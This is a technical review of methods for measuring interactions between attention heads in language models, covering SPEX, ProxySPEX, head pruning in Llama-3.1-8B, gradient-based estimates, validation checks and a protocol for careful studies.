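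Using the same prompts for every set can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose each score has a variance of 1 across prompts, with correlations of 0.9 between sets that differ by one head and 0.85 between sets that differ by two. With separate prompts for each set, the mixed difference has a variance of 4. With shared prompts, the variance is 4 − 2(3.6) + 2(1.7) = 0.2, so the experimenter needs a twentieth as many prompts for the same precision. But sharing prompts increases the variance if a and d are positively correlated, b and c are too, and the two pairs are uncorrelated with each other.

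### SPEX: finding the few interactions that matter

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, save runs by assuming that only a few of the possible interactions are large. They describe the value function by its Fourier coefficients, one for each set T of heads:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T).

Each set adds F(T) to the score if an even number of its heads are intact, and subtracts it if an odd number are. In the running example, the coefficient is 3/8 for the empty set, −3/8 for C, −1/8 for A, B and AB, and +1/8 for AC, BC and ABC.

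SPEX looks for the large coefficients in three stages:

1. It scores a family of 256 masks, where a mask is a choice of which parts to ablate. So few masks can't separate all the coefficients, which fall into 256 groups, and the scores reveal only the total of each group. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one.
2. It scores the family again after switching the state of certain parts in every mask. This reverses the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the switched parts. Over several such changes, the pattern of signs identifies T. The method takes the changes from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, so that it can still identify T when noise gives some signs the wrong value.
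3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches again, because a group that had two large coefficients may now have only one.

Kang and colleagues repeat this with three families of masks. The number of runs is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n, where the 5 sets how large an interaction the code can reliably identify. This comes to about 27,500 runs for 144 heads and 38,400 for 1,024 heads, so seven times as many heads require only 40% more runs.

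Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by removing words, sentences or image patches from inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. They did not ablate heads. For long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs better than methods without interaction terms did. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the large coefficients are not sparse. They choose all the masks in advance, so early results can't guide later runs.

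### ProxySPEX: boosted trees as a stand-in

Tens of thousands of runs are still too many for a large model. In ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues reduced the number by training a simple model to imitate the value function and then reading the interactions from the imitation. The method has four steps:

1. Draw random masks, in which each head has an even chance of being intact, and score the model on each one.
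2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, which takes no further runs of the language model, and keep the largest.
4. Refit the remaining coefficients to the original scores if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

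A decision tree represents an interaction by splitting on one head inside a branch for another. One tree for the running example splits first on C and predicts 0 if C is not intact. If C is intact, the tree splits on A and predicts 1 if A is intact. If A is not intact, it splits on B. This tree reproduces v for all eight subsets.

Trees work well if the smaller parts of large interactions also have large effects, because a tree chooses its splits one at a time. Butler and colleagues tested for this pattern on 20 examples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. They removed one part at a time from the sets with the largest coefficients and found that, on average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest. They did not report the same test for attention heads, but AND and OR pairs both have the pattern, since the coefficients of the single heads are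 as large as that of the pair. The earlier example of two neurons that help only if both are present or both are absent does not have it. Its single-neuron coefficients are 0, so a tree gains nothing from its first split and may never try the second. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on interactions that lack this pattern.

Butler and colleagues report that, on the two input tasks, ProxySPEX needed 7 to 13 times fewer runs than SPEX to predict the model's output equally well, depending on the accuracy they required.

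The coefficients convert directly into the SII:

SII(i, j) = 4 × [F(ij) + ⅓ Σ F(sets of four) + ⅕ Σ F(sets of six) + …],

where each sum runs over the sets that contain both i and j. Sets with an odd number of heads drop out. The running example has no set of four, so the SII of A and C is 4 × 1/8 = +1/2, and that of A and B is 4 × (−1/8) = −1/2, as before.

### Pruning heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the 231 high-school US history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Their value function scored each set of heads by the share of 120 questions that the model answered correctly. They kept the other 111 questions for testing.

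They ablated heads only within three groups of layers, which were layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, counting from 1. Each group has 96 heads, and the rest of the model stayed intact. They replaced the output of each ablated head with zero and scaled up the remaining heads in its layer to compensate. For instance, when they ablated half of a layer's heads, they doubled the outputs of the others. For each group they scored 5,000 random sets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 processor.

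They then used the results to prune the model, keeping 50%, 66% or 83% of the heads in a group, and compared three ways of choosing which heads to keep. With ProxySPEX, they kept the set for which the fitted model predicted the highest accuracy. With LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero, they did the same using the same 5,000 results but no interaction terms. For the third method, they scored 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the best. ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all nine comparisons. The table gives the gains marked in the paper's chart and the shares of the fitted model's spectral energy that come from single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Spectral energy is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, and each share is the fraction of the variation in predicted accuracy that those terms account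 for.

| Layers | Gain, 50% kept | Gain, 66% kept | Gain, 83% kept | Single heads | Within a layer | Across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +11% | +2% | +4% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | +6% | +1% | +5% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | +1% | +3% | +3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The comparison with LASSO directly tests additive scores, because both methods learn from the same runs and only one has interaction terms. The method with interaction terms consistently does better, but most of the gains are small. With 111 test questions, a gain of 1% is about one question, and the largest gain is about a dozen. Interactions account for 20% of the energy in the first three layers and 49% in the last three, yet the largest gain is in the first three. The strength of the interactions between heads therefore doesn't show how much a pruning method would benefit from including them.

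The study's main finding about how heads interact is that the share of within-layer interactions rises with depth, from 8% to 39%. The rise is larger than it looks, since only about a third of the possible pairs in each group are within a layer. But part of it may come from the ablation method, which rescales the heads left in a layer. Suppose a layer has two heads that each add 1 to the score, and everything after them is linear. With both intact, the score is 2. With one ablated, the rescaling doubles the other, so the score is still 2, and with both ablated it is 0. The mixed difference is then 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, a redundancy that comes entirely from the rescaling. This effect occurs only within layers, because each layer is rescaled separately. Butler and colleagues rescaled all three groups the same way, so the rescaling alone may not explain the rise, but its effect could depend on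 how later layers process the result.

Scoring by accuracy can also make heads look redundant when their effects on the logits simply add, as scoring by probability did in the earlier two-name example. Repeating the study with logit differences and mean ablation, without rescaling, would show how much of the within-layer share remains.

Butler and colleagues also do not report which heads interact or whether the interactions are synergistic or redundant, although their coefficients contain this information. The three groups include only 13,680 of the model's 523,776 pairs (2.6%), and no pair that links an early layer to a middle or late one. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, many of the measured synergies are between heads several layers apart.

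### Ablating half of a whole model

Extending the study to all 1,024 heads looks feasible. The study used 5,000 masks for 96 heads, which is about 8n log₂ n, where n is the number of heads. The same formula gives 81,920 masks for 1,024 heads, which would take about 39 hours on one processor at 1.7 seconds per mask.

Computing interactions for a whole model is difficult because random masks remove half of the heads they apply to. The published study left 29 of the 32 layers intact. A model that loses half the heads in every layer would probably answer most questions at random, so its score would be close to 25% for nearly every mask. Boosted trees can't learn interactions from scores that hardly vary. The SII has a similar problem, because it puts half of its weight on contexts with fewer than half of the heads intact.

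Masks that keep 90% of the heads would damage the model less than masks that keep half, but only 1 in 100 would remove both heads of a given pair, compared with 1 in 4. The estimates would also average over contexts differently from the SII or the Banzhaf interaction. For whole models, the choice of contexts may therefore matter more than the number of runs.

### Gates and second derivatives

Gradients offer a way to estimate many pairs without ablating them one by one. Give each head a gate x between 0 and 1 and replace its output with

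x × (its normal output) + (1 − x) × (its ablated value).

These gates work like the dials used earlier, so the mixed second derivative of the score with respect to two gates is the off-diagonal Hessian term for that pair.

For one kind of function, these derivatives give the SII exactly. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the multilinear extension of v, which is the expected score when each head is independently intact with a probability equal to its gate. If all gates are at t, the mixed second derivative for a pair is its expected mixed difference when every other head is intact with probability t. Letting t run evenly from 0 to 1 gives each context size the same total weight, which is how the SII weights them. So

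SII(i, j) = the average over t from 0 to 1 of ∂²v/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, with all gates at t.

For the running example, the multilinear extension is v = c(a + b − ab). The mixed second derivative for A and C is 1 − b, which becomes 1 − t along the diagonal and averages to +1/2. For A and B it is −c, which becomes −t and averages to −1/2. Both averages match the SII.

The other indices average the same derivatives with different weights. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove this for Shapley–Taylor, and the remaining rows follow from the definitions of the indices.

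| Index | Weight at t | AC | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | All at t = 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 2(1 − t) | +2/3 | −1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 6t(1 − t) | +1/2 | −1/2 |

An experimenter who stores the derivatives at several values of t can compute all four indices from them and see whether a pair's interaction changes sign as t varies.

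#### One product for a whole row

For GPT-2 small, the Hessian of the score with respect to the gates is a 144 × 144 matrix. The Hessian-vector product, used earlier to correct single-head estimates, can also give a whole row at once. If the vector has a 1 for head 9.9 and a 0 for every other head, the product is the row for head 9.9, which contains its interactions with all 143 other heads.

According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, one product takes about three times as long as a backward pass, or roughly six forward passes. All 144 rows at one value of t therefore take about as much computation as 864 forward passes, and ten values of t take about as much as 8,640. Measuring every pair exactly in one context takes 10,441 runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, all rows at one value of t take about as much computation as 6,100 forward passes, roughly 1/85 of what exact measurement takes.

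The same paper estimates that joint terms for n components would need on the order of n² products. With a single gate for each head, n products are enough, because each one returns a full row, which contains one head's interactions with all the others. If the vector has a 1 for each of the three name movers, a single product gives every other head's total interaction with the group. This would be a quick way to look for backup heads.

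#### Why the estimate is only approximate

Applying this identity to attention heads is derived from the definitions rather than taken from a published, tested method. It is only approximate for a real network, where a gate at 0.5 makes the head always write a half-strength mixture, whereas in the multilinear extension it means the head is fully intact half of the time. The two agree only if the score is multilinear in the gates, which the softmax, normalization steps and MLPs all prevent.

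The error can be large. Suppose two heads each send a signal of 1 to a neuron that responds only to the part of their sum above 1, so that the score is max(0, a + b − 1). This is an AND pair with a mixed difference of +1. But the score is linear on each side of the line a + b = 1, so its second derivative is 0 off that line, and the estimate is 0 unless one of the sampled values of t falls exactly on it. The activation functions in GPT-2 and Llama are smoother, so the second derivative would be nonzero at several sampled values of t. Even then, the average along the diagonal would be about 1/2 instead of 1.

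In a smooth network, averaging the mixed second derivative over the whole square of settings for two gates, instead of along the diagonal, gives the mixed difference exactly if the other gates are held at 0 or 1. But each pair has a different square, so a whole row can no longer be computed at once.

#### Integrated Hessians

An existing method, Integrated Hessians, also averages second derivatives along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. It extends integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, from single inputs to pairs. Applied to gates, it would use the same derivatives as the SII estimate, but with weights proportional to −t ln t. These weights are 0 at both ends of the path and highest near t = 0.37. For a pair, they give

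- A and C: +5/36
- A and B: −4/36.

The method counts each pair twice, once in each order, and assigns the remaining 2/3 of the score to single heads. Its scores therefore add up to the model's total score of 1, unlike the SII's. The signs agree in this example, but the method also relies on partly open gates and is no better at estimating the SII in a real network.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that its multi-step correction has lower errors than Integrated Hessians on all nine tasks with smaller models, by 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points. That comparison concerns the effects of single components. It shows that researchers can compute second derivatives in models of up to 9 billion parameters, but not how accurate those derivatives are for pairs of components.

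### Choosing heads for an exact calculation

Approximate scores may be good enough to choose which heads to include in an exact calculation. Dhamdhere and colleagues did something similar for words, using integrated gradients to find the most influential words in a text and then computing the Shapley–Taylor index exactly for that small set.

In the running example, selecting attention heads by their single-head scores would discard A and B. Selecting them by second derivatives with all gates open would keep both, because their pair term is −1. Scoring all eight subsets of the three heads would then reveal their synergies with C.

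A shortlist made only from the intact model can still miss heads that have more than one backup. If any one of three heads is enough, removing one or two changes nothing, and every first and second derivative of the multilinear extension is 0 when all gates are open. With all gates half open (t = 1/2), the second derivative for each pair is −1/2. The IOI circuit has three name movers and eight backups, so a search for redundant heads should also compute derivatives with gates partly closed.

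## How an interaction score is checked

No one knows the true interactions between the heads of a language model, so researchers have to check interaction scores indirectly. They can try the method on functions or models they built themselves, compare fast estimates with exact ones, use the scores to predict the results of new ablations, or change the experiment and see which scores stay about the same. Passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the others.

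### Functions with planted interactions

The test that takes the least compute replaces the language model with a formula whose interactions the experimenter has chosen. Butler and colleagues built two kinds of formula from ten random sets of five inputs. In the first kind, only those ten sets have nonzero Fourier coefficients. In the second, all subsets of the ten sets have nonzero coefficients too. Boosted trees predicted the second kind far better than linear regression, random forests or neural networks did. They struggled with the first kind, a weakness that testing only the second would have missed.

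*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* found a limit of diamond sampling in the same way. Using the same samples for all four terms of the mixed difference cut its variance by a factor of 3.6 on the data with eight inputs of known roles, but raised it by about 16% on the three-way XOR.

A low correlation can understate how well the scores rank pairs. In the eight-input data, the paper's scores for redundancy had a correlation of 0.26 with the truth and a rank correlation of 0.27. But only one of the 28 pairs is truly redundant, so the rank correlation cannot exceed 0.32 if no scores are tied. A value of 0.27 would put the redundant pair about third of 28 on average. So the method ranks the right pair near the top but does not separate it clearly from the other pairs.

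For attention heads, a useful set of planted functions would contain an AND pair, an OR pair, the running example with heads A, B and C, and a purely additive function, all with realistic noise. Any interaction a method finds in the additive function is a false alarm. These tests cover only the kinds of interaction the experimenter thought of, and a language model may contain others.

### Models compiled from programs

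Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, producing a test model that is closer to a real one. The experimenter knows what every component does because the program specifies it. InterpBench, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, includes 129 such programs in its repository.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and the rest of the model in 129 models. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Even in the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

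The zeros occur because Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can produce an interaction only if a later operation combines its output with something else that differs between the two prompts, for example by comparing two counts. Otherwise the effects add. Trained models don't have this separation, so a method that ignores interactions can do well on these programs and badly on GPT-2.

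A pair of components can have a nonzero mixed difference even when the result here is zero. Suppose P writes a signal and Q passes it to the output, which adds 1 to the score. Noising and denoising P both change the score by 1, so P has no interaction with the rest of the model. But ablating P, Q or both lowers the score by 1 in each case, so the pair's mixed difference is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. The 99 programs can therefore still test whether a method finds relays. They contain hardly anything like a backup head or a joint computation, so they are more useful for testing whether a method falsely reports these than whether it detects them.

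### Exact tables for small groups of heads

With about ten heads, an experimenter can score every subset of a real model and use the result to grade a sampling method. Once the 1,024 scores are stored, the test needs no more model runs:

1. Compute the exact index for all 45 pairs from the full table.
2. Give the sampling method a few hundred of the stored scores and record its estimates.
3. Repeat this a thousand times with new random draws.
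4. Check the average error, and check that the method's 95% intervals contain the exact value about 95% of the time.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* used the full tables of its planted examples to check the noise in each score. It re-estimated the value of every subset from fewer background samples and confirmed that the largest error shrank as the number of samples increased. This does not test the effect of skipping subsets, which is the main difficulty with larger groups.

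The paper's own results allow such a test. Every context in its ten-head analysis is also possible in its 26-head analysis, because the 16 extra heads can all stay in the same state as before. Adding those heads therefore cannot lower the largest mixed difference or raise a head's smallest gain. Yet for the same six pairs of S-inhibition heads, the reported average synergy falls from 0.200 to 0.148, and the smallest gain of head 9.6 rises from −1.21 to −1.06. Unless the two analyses used different prompts, the larger one missed some of the extreme contexts.

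An estimator that works for ten heads may still fail for 144, because much of the Shapley interaction index (SII) average for a whole model comes from contexts in which many heads are removed, and the ten-head table contains none of these.

### Predicting unseen ablations

If pair scores describe something real, they should help to predict what happens when the experimenter ablates a new set of heads. The test compares two models fitted to the same runs:

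1. Draw several thousand random sets of heads, score the language model on each, and put a fifth of them aside.
2. Fit an additive model to the rest, with one number per head.
3. Fit a second model to the same runs, with an additional number per pair. Use cross-validation within these runs to decide how strongly to shrink the pair terms, since 144 heads have 10,296 of them.
4. Predict the scores of the sets put aside and compute R² for each model.

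R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean score. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the mean, and negative for anything worse.

The running example has known answers. The table gives the best possible R² when each head has a 50% or a 10% chance of being ablated.

| Model | 50% ablated | 10% ablated |
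|---|---|---|
| One number per head | 73% | 92% |
| Numbers for heads and pairs | 93% | 99% |

The circuit is the same in both columns, but the gain from pair terms drops from 20 points to 7. Low ablation rates favored the additive scores of Shah and colleagues for the same reason. At the 10% rate, the additive model explains 92% of the variance, but it predicts a score of 0.83 instead of the true score of 0 when A and B are both missing. Studies should therefore report the ablation rate and include a separate test on sets chosen to remove several heads with the same role.

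The additive baseline also has to be the best available additive model. In the running example, adding up Shapley values gives an R² of 64% at the 50% rate, below the fitted model's 73%, so using Shapley values as the baseline would exaggerate the gain from pair terms. In experiments on words and image patches, Butler and colleagues use LASSO as the additive baseline, citing earlier results in which attribution scores such as SHAP had a negative R².

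On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX was roughly 15–25% more accurate on average than LASSO, an additive model. LASSO also stopped improving as the number of training runs grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. This pattern is better evidence of interactions than an accuracy gap at one sample size, because an additive model that stops improving with more data probably lacks interaction terms.

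Butler and colleagues report the accuracy of models with pruned attention heads, but no R² on unseen sets of heads. Pruning tests only the set that each fitted model ranks highest, so it doesn't show how well the fitted model predicts typical sets, which R² would measure. They had 5,000 scored sets for each group of layers, so they could have held out 1,000 to compute R² without running the language model again.

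A gain counts as evidence of interactions if it is larger than the gain in simulated data that has none. The experimenter simulates this data by generating scores from the fitted additive model and adding noise of the measured size, then repeats the whole comparison. Noise also limits how much variance interactions can explain. If 10% of the variance in the test scores comes from the choice of prompts, no model can explain more than 90% on new prompts, so an additive R² of 85% leaves at most 5 percentage points for interactions.

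Swapping pair terms between heads that do similar things can leave the predictions almost unchanged, so even a clear gain in prediction accuracy does not confirm that a particular pair interacts. A list of interacting pairs needs its own tests.

### Agreement with known roles

In the IOI circuit, the scores can be compared with the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to heads in 2022. The synergy between the early heads and the S-inhibition heads matches those roles. But researchers found the backup name movers by removing the name movers and looking for heads whose contribution grew, which already measures redundancy. A redundancy score that picks out those heads therefore partly repeats the procedure that defined them. The comparison can still fail, as it did for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which hardly respond to the loss of the name movers.

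Choosing heads by role weakens the test. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* selected ten heads to cover five roles, then checked the choice by leaving heads out or swapping them for others with the same role. The ranking of role pairs hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9. Because the substitutes came from the same roles, the check could not reveal strong interactions with heads outside the published circuit.

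A stricter test would score pairs among all 144 heads without using the labels, then look up the roles of the highest-scoring pairs. It would also compare those pairs with random pairs from the same layers. Roles are concentrated in certain layers, so a score that depends only on layer would match many of them.

Most tasks have no such labels. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that the clear division of labor in the IOI circuit "cannot be assumed for arbitrary models and tasks". They add that interactions are hard to interpret when functions are spread over many components.

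### Changing the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation experiment. They compared seven well-known circuit studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one of them. Each choice can also change a pair's interaction score:

| Choice | Options | Effect on a pair's score |
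|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole heads, their query, key and value inputs, neurons | Whole-head ablation hides which input carries the interaction |
| Component | Node, edge, complete path | A node change reaches every later component, an edge change only one |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, another prompt | Determines what information the ablation removes |
| Token positions | All, or selected ones | Heads may interact at one position only |
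| Direction | Destroy the clean signal, or restore it | Determines whether the context is intact or corrupted |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Determines which other heads are missing |

Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's faithfulness score is highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in method. They conclude that the score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform. For example, Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves in place connections between the remaining heads that are not part of the circuit they described.

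Their results concern whole circuits, not pairs. For pairs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues provide a small comparison on the early MLPs of the Greater-Than circuit, again with signs reversed to match the mixed difference:

| Pair | Mean ablation | Value from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | +0.286 | +0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | +0.391 | +0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | +0.361 | +0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | −0.216 | −0.194 |
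| MLP1 and MLP3 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | −0.134 | −0.087 |

All six signs agree. The four largest values change by about 10% or less, and the two smallest change by a third or more. This is an easy test because both replacements come from the same set of prompts, in which the starting year always ends in 01. Zero ablation would have been a harder test.

Ablation can also put the model into states that never occur in normal use. According to Miller and colleagues, replacing outputs with zeros or random noise is most likely to do this, while means and values from other prompts stay closer to the usual range. Even if each replaced output is normal on its own, the combination may not be, and an interaction score depends on combinations. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite Grant, Han and colleagues' *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2026)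 among the works that trace some puzzling results to how researchers construct their interventions.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* rejects this objection, arguing that the intervention defines the score, so the model's behavior in unusual states is part of what the score measures. This makes the score well defined but doesn't show that it is relevant to how the model normally works. An experimenter can check its relevance by recording the size and direction of the residual stream on ordinary prompts, then recomputing each pair's score without the contexts that put the residual stream far outside that range.

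### Changing the prompts or the group of heads

The choice of counterfactual prompt can matter more than the choice between mean and resampled values, as the earlier comparison of two kinds of IOI prompt showed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, as further evidence that circuit evaluations vary with the ablation method, the prompts and the sample of data.

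Adding heads to the group changes the scores because it changes the contexts. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, restoring head 8.6 alone raises the logit difference by 0.47 when the other nine heads are ablated, but by only 0.02 when 25 others are. For head 9.6, the effect changes from +0.15 to −0.30. These values measure different effects, so an interaction score is incomplete without a list of the heads in the group.

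### Changing the output scale

In the earlier two-name example, two heads with additive effects on the logits looked redundant when measured in probability. On a harder prompt, they can look synergistic. Suppose each head adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, whatever the other does. The log-odds start at −3 on a hard prompt and at −1 on an easier one.

| Prompt and scale | Neither head | One head | Both heads | Mixed difference |
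|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, log-odds | −3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Hard, probability | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.24 |
| Hard, accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Easier, log-odds | −1 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Easier, probability | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | −0.24 |
| Easier, accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The heads do the same thing on both prompts, yet they look synergistic on the hard one and redundant on the easier one. A data set with equal numbers of each kind of prompt would give an average interaction of 0 on all three scales. Otherwise, the average in probability or accuracy would be positive if most prompts were hard and negative if most were easier.

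If a head helps when its partner is absent and harms when its partner is present, no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can make the two heads' effects additive. Backup head 11.2 may be an example, because its average effect changes sign when the name movers are removed. To confirm this, a researcher would have to check whether the sign also changes on individual prompts.

The held-out test can include a third model that adds up one number per head and passes the total through a single fitted curve. If this model predicts new ablations as well as the model with pair terms, the apparent interactions probably come from the scale on which the output is measured rather than from particular pairs of heads.

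### How many pairs would pass by chance

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each pair of heads, based on the variation over 1,000 prompt pairs. The widest interval for a pair with an S-inhibition head is ±0.032. With only 30 prompts, it would be about ±0.18, which is larger than most of the effects they report.

These intervals treat the prompts as independent, but IOI prompts come from only 15 templates. If a tenth of the variation in a mixed difference lies between templates, accounting for this makes the interval almost three times as wide. A simple way to do so is to resample whole templates instead of single prompts.

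A search over all heads also has to correct for the number of pairs tested. If no heads in GPT-2 small interacted, about 515 of the 10,296 pairs would still pass a test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so an estimate has to lie about 4.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2. For the widest interval above, that means a mixed difference of at least 0.075. Testing only 44 pairs chosen in advance lowers the threshold to about 3.3 standard errors, which is a good reason to write down the expected pairs before measuring them. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* uses this correction when it compares eight other indices with its own method, but not for its pairs of heads.

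Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when pairs share heads, because their errors are related. The experimenter can instead build a null distribution from the data:

1. Compute every pair's mixed difference on every prompt.
2. For each template, flip a coin and reverse the signs of all its mixed differences if it lands heads.
3. Average over prompts and record the largest absolute value among the 10,296 pairs.
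4. Repeat several thousand times, and use the value that only 5% of the repeats exceed as the threshold.

This check keeps the relations between pairs and needs no new model runs. However, it assumes that positive and negative values are equally likely when there is no interaction, and 15 templates are few for such a strict threshold.

With enough prompts, almost every pair of heads in a nonlinear network will have an interaction score statistically different from zero. The interaction between heads 2.2 and 7.3 is statistically clear but is only 0.004, about a thousandth of the model's usual logit difference. A second comparison, with random pairs that have similar layers and single-head effects, shows whether a pair's interaction is unusually large.

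### A protocol for a careful study

1. Before measuring, write down the heads, the index, the replacement values, the prompts, the output scale and the sign convention, along with any pairs expected to interact.
2. Run the estimator on planted AND, OR and additive functions with realistic noise.
3. Score every subset of about ten heads in the real model and compare the sampled estimates with the exact values.
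4. Repeat the main measurement with a second replacement value and a second kind of counterfactual prompt, and report which signs change.
5. Use the logit difference as the main score and give the probability alongside it.
6. Compare pair terms with the best additive model on unseen sets of heads, at two or more ablation rates.
7. Compute intervals over templates, correct for every pair tested, and measure the strongest pairs again on new prompts.
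8. Use path patching on those pairs to find out whether one head reads the other's output.
9. Publish the score of every ablated run, so that others can compute a different index from the same data.
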